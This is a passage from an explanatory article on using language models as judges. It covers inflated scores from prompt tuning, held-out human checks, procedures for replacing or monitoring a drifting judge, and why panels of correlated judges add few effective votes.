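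Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left plenty of room for the pass rate to exceed it. When Zhou allowed reasoning, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to between 9 and 13 points. A pass rate can't exceed the true rate by more than the share of wrong answers. If people would pass 90% of the shop's replies, tuning could inflate the score by at most ten points, but that is enough to hide every failure.

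A judge may also be too imprecise to guide small revisions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert images of tables into HTML and revise each result seven times. No method of choosing among the versions by the judge's scores did better on both datasets than keeping the first version.

Tuning with a judge can still work. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox adjusted its judges to agree with human labels, then used them to improve the prompt for Dash. It reports 26% fewer incomplete answers after launch but doesn't specify whether people or the same judges counted them. The figure would be much weaker evidence if the judges did. The team did keep most edits small and compare each new prompt with the live one on the same examples.

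The usual safeguard against overfitting a prompt is to keep some test items out of the tuning. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 items used for tuning and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, so the gain wasn't limited to the items used for tuning. But the same judge graded both groups, so this comparison can't show whether the prompt was overfitted to that judge.

A second judge that plays no part in the tuning is a better test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A consistently generous judge gives higher scores throughout training, but its generosity can't make its scores rise while the other judge's fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three judges for the same purpose. If the scores diverge, the team should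 stop tuning and read the model's answers. Agreement is less conclusive, because in Zhou's experiment a panel of judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

Changing how the judge works helped much more. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt just told it to recompute the solution. The shop could have its judge write down what the policy allows this customer before comparing it with the reply. The benefit may be smaller there, because Zhou's maths problems have a single correct number, while a returns policy can be open to interpretation.

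The strongest check is human labels that the tuning never uses. After a round of prompt changes, people at the shop could grade 200 random replies from the tuned assistant and the earlier release's replies to the same messages, without knowing which is which. If the judge's score has risen by six points and the human pass rate hasn't moved, the shop should suspect that the tuning has mostly improved the score rather than the replies. The developers can then study those labels to see what went wrong, but the next check will need new ones.

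## Replacing a judge or using several

A release gate compares scores from different months, which makes sense only if the same judge produced them. The shop will have to change its judge eventually, because providers retire old models. The provider may also change the judge without telling anyone.

### Why the score series breaks

The shop's judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 70% of bad ones. Suppose its replacement passes 96% of good replies and fails 80% of bad ones. If people would pass 90% of the assistant's replies, the old judge would pass 84.0% of them and the new one 88.4%. The dashboard would show a rise of 4.4 points even though the assistant hadn't changed.

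You can't predict whether a judge will score higher or lower than the old one just from knowing that it's newer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of several models gave the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and this change may well be an improvement.

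Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its replies looked normal because they all parsed and gave reasons specific to each proposal. The model did distinguish between items in a test on code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly fixed the problem on proposals. A team would therefore have to test a new judge on the team's own task to find such a fault.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the team can recalibrate. If the order of the items has changed, the team has to regrade the old outputs with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the new judge no longer separates good from bad, the team shouldn't use it.

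### A replacement procedure

1. Freeze a set of stored outputs. For the shop, this would be the 500 gold replies, the severe cases and a few hundred recent replies, each with the policy that applied at the time.
2. Grade all of them with both judges, each in its full production configuration. Run the old judge twice.
3. Compare both judges with the human labels, separately for good replies, bad replies and each important slice.
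4. Test the paired differences, using the replies on which only one judge was right.
5. Calculate the new judge's sensitivity and specificity for later corrections.
6. Set new thresholds for the release gate.
7. Mark the break in the record, with the date, both configurations and both judges' scores for the same release.

The team has to do this before the provider retires the old judge. The second run of the old judge shows how many verdicts change even when the judge stays the same. Zhang and Yang report that switching to Mistral Small 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, only 14 points more than regrading with the same version did.

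Suppose the shop gets these results on its gold set:

| | Old judge right | New judge right | Only old judge right | Only new judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 good replies | 405 | 432 | 12 | 39 |
| 50 bad replies | 35 | 40 | 4 | 9 |
| All 500 | 440 | 472 | 16 | 48 |

McNemar's test on the 16–48 split gives a p-value below 0.001, so the new judge is more accurate overall. For the bad replies alone, the split is 4–9 and the p-value is 0.27, so the shop can't yet tell whether the new judge catches more failures, which may be what it cares about most.

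The gate needs new thresholds because the current ones are on the old judge's scale. An assistant with a true pass rate of 85% scores about 81% with the old judge and 85% with the new one. If the shop kept the raw threshold of 81%, an assistant with a true pass rate of 80% could pass. The gate also limits the true drop to three points, which is 1.8 points in the old judge's scores and 2.3 in the new judge's.

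Adding 4.4 points to all the old scores would be a mistake, because the difference between the judges depends on the true rate. At a true rate of 70%, it would be only 1.2 points. If the shop has kept the replies from earlier releases, it can grade them with the new judge and draw a new line on the chart. Otherwise it should leave a visible gap on the chart. It should also avoid changing the judge and the assistant in the same week.

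A small test set can show that two judges differ but not by how much. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the models' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the 48 test proposals and 33% of the larger pool.

### Whether the newer judge is better

Yang and colleagues tested two ways to upgrade a judge. The first was to use larger models, going from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to versions with 4, 14 and 32 billion. The second was to use newer releases from the same company, going from MiniMax M2 to M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. They used four datasets: LLMBar (adversarial pairs of answers), PandaLM (general pairs), a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, and 200 technical answers from Judge's Verdict.

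They ran 18 paired tests between neighbouring models and applied a Holm correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when there are many tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters remained significant after the correction. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved accuracy on the Arena sample. None of the nine tests between MiniMax releases was significant even before the correction, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points.

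The releases may still differ in quality, since a test on LLMBar's 419 items could easily miss a gain of two points, but a team shouldn't assume a gain. The largest Qwen3 model was no better than the smallest on PandaLM (76.9% against 77.9%) or Judge's Verdict (53.0% against 59.5%), and no judge was best on every dataset.

The order of the answers affected stronger judges less, but it still affected them. Swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax releases, of which the newest, M2.7, had the highest rate. The shop should therefore repeat its bias tests whenever it replaces the judge.

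The debates by Yang and colleagues ran for up to three rounds on LLMBar. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 points between the first verdicts and the last. Pairs from the same family and pairs of top judges gained 0.5 to 5 points. We can't conclude from this that weak judges learn from strong ones, because unreadable first verdicts counted as votes for answer A and the records of which verdicts could be parsed are missing. A judge that only fixed its format in a later round could look as if it had changed its mind.

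Even without that problem, the result would be weak evidence for debate, because Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 scored 89.7% together and GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone.

### Comparisons can survive a change of judge

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how compressing language models affects their answers to financial questions, comparing different sets of sample text used to guide the compression. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the free-form answers, and then Claude Sonnet 5 regraded every configuration. Claude's scores were 4 to 15 points higher, but every significant difference between the sets of sample text stayed significant and kept its direction.

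The two judges, DeepSeek and Claude, agreed on 91.6% of the 3,000 responses used to check them. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements without seeing the verdicts. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with these labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject answers the researcher accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers the researcher rejected, which helps explain the gap in their scores.

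This is reassuring for comparisons, but some of the effects were very large, and one type of compression lowered scores by more than 40 points. Changing judges can also shift one system's score by 4 points and another's by 15, which could reverse a small difference. The shop's two releases were two points apart, so the shop would have to grade both with the new judge before relying on the comparison.

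### Re-checking a judge whose name hasn't changed

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 hosted models over more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year.

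The rate was 2.2 changes a year at the provider Fireworks, while the 19 OpenAI models showed none. Those models were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so their true rate could still be about 0.4 a year. The method also can't tell a new model from new server software, and it can't show whether a change would affect a judge's verdicts.

The shop can check the verdicts by having the judge regrade a fixed set of labelled replies. Because the replies and labels stay the same, any change beyond normal variation must come from the judge. If the dashboard score falls while these verdicts hold steady, the cause is more likely to be a change in the assistant or the mix of customers.

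*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how many fixed items a monitor needs to detect a change of judge. In simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 50 fixed items and one regraded for every 20 new outputs, the monitor detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 fixed items and one regraded for every five new outputs, it detected the change in 100% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another.

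Checking too rarely can also lead a team to blame the product for a change in the judge. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the monitor with 50 fixed items wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset, because the alarm for falling quality went off first.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every regraded item causes false alarms. At the 5% level, this raised an alarm in 67% to 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, with winnings that grow if the scores keep moving in one direction. It raises an alarm when the winnings reach a set level. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 10%, however often the team checks.

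These studies don't give a schedule for regrading. The shop could reasonably regrade 200 gold replies every month, before each release decision, and after any unexplained jump in the score. Each round takes 200 judge calls and no new labels. In the earlier repetition test, 3.8% of verdicts changed, so about eight changes in 200 would be normal.

The shop could set the alarm at 16. An unchanged judge would reach 16 in about 0.4% of checks, so monthly checks would give a false alarm in roughly one year out of 20. A threshold with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month would give at least one in nearly half of all years. The check will often miss small changes. If an update altered another 3% of verdicts, the count would average only about 14, which is below the alarm.

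After a real alarm, the shop should follow the replacement procedure. If the old judge no longer exists by then, its stored verdicts on the gold set will be the only basis for comparison.

### Why five votes barely beat one

If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. Repeated votes from one judge are far from independent, because a judge that misreads a reply once will probably misread it again. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of repeated votes on LLMBar, where 0 means independence and 1 means all votes are wrong on the same items. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

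Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert such correlations into a number of independent votes:

`effective votes = votes / (1 + (votes − 1) × average correlation)`

The table applies it to five votes. The accuracies come from the statistical model that Yang and colleagues used, which predicted the accuracy of their repeated-vote panels to within two points.

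| Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority if each vote is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 94.2% |
| 0.69 (MiniMax) | 1.3 | 80.7% |
| 0.95 (Qwen3) | 1.04 | 80.0% |

In the experiment, the smallest Qwen3 judge was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It did worse than a coin toss, so adding independent votes would have made it slightly less accurate.

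Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than their number suggests. Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

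Some of this correlation may come from sentences people disagreed about, since every judge can miss a narrow majority. But even when at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

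When several judges agree, they may share a mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 items on which a judge called Jev was confident and wrong. The median of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.36 both between two judges and between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42, much closer to the 0.47 between two people. The shop's question is more like the checkable criterion.

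*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) similarly found that, on human rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. Both groups still ranked the three tested set-ups in the same order.

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answers when financial questions were reworded. About 60% of all wrong answers were highly consistent across rewordings. The two models were consistently wrong on the same question 3.5 times as often as expected by chance, though this is partly because some questions are hard for everyone.

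Highly consistent answers were still more likely to be right. By the published counts, about 6% of them were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that consistency was a much weaker signal on very hard science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Neither study tested judges, and the shop's judge can read the policy, so these error rates don't apply to it.

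### When a panel is worth its cost

Averaging several judges' scores removes random variation and the quirks of individual judges. Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges' scores for acceptable language with the average of two people's scores. The correlation was about 0.25 for one judge, about 0.38 for the average of five judges, and 0.43 for a third person. They stress that even an unlimited number of these judges would reach only about 0.40, because the judges differ from people in similar ways. A panel is still a large improvement over one judge, although comparing it with a single person favors the panel.

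A panel also helps a team without labels avoid relying on one bad judge. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the panel reached 72.0%, so using the panel was better on average than picking one judge at random. A team with labels can usually do better by using them to find the best judge.

Extra judges help most when they contribute different information. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) start with the best judge on a labelled set and add another only if it reduces the error on held-out labelled items. Their method can also call a judge only on the subsets of items where it helps. On LLMBar, the best single judge scored 68.2%, all seven judges together scored 66.9%, and a selection averaging 3.5 calls per item scored 73.3%. On two other datasets, the method stopped after one judge. Most of these judges were small models, so the numbers may differ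 for stronger ones.

At the shop, a second judge is most useful for finding replies for people to read. In the earlier sampling example, reading the 60 replies that only the second judge marked as failures would uncover 24 of the roughly 30 failures the shop's judge had missed.

In Kohli's data, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But the disputed items made up two thirds of the dataset, far too many for people to read in most projects. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ranks panel decisions by risk, using disagreement and other signals, such as whether small changes to the input alter the verdicts. This ranking can flag some errors on which the judges agree. *JuryProbe* (2026) has risky approvals of factual claims checked against sources. The shop's judge already does this by reading the policy.

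If the shop uses a panel for the published score, it has to measure the sensitivity and specificity of the combined verdict. These depend on the voting rule, as they did with MagicSchool's repeated runs. Each hosted model added to the panel can also change without notice. The monthly check should cover each judge separately, because a majority verdict can stay the same after one member has changed.
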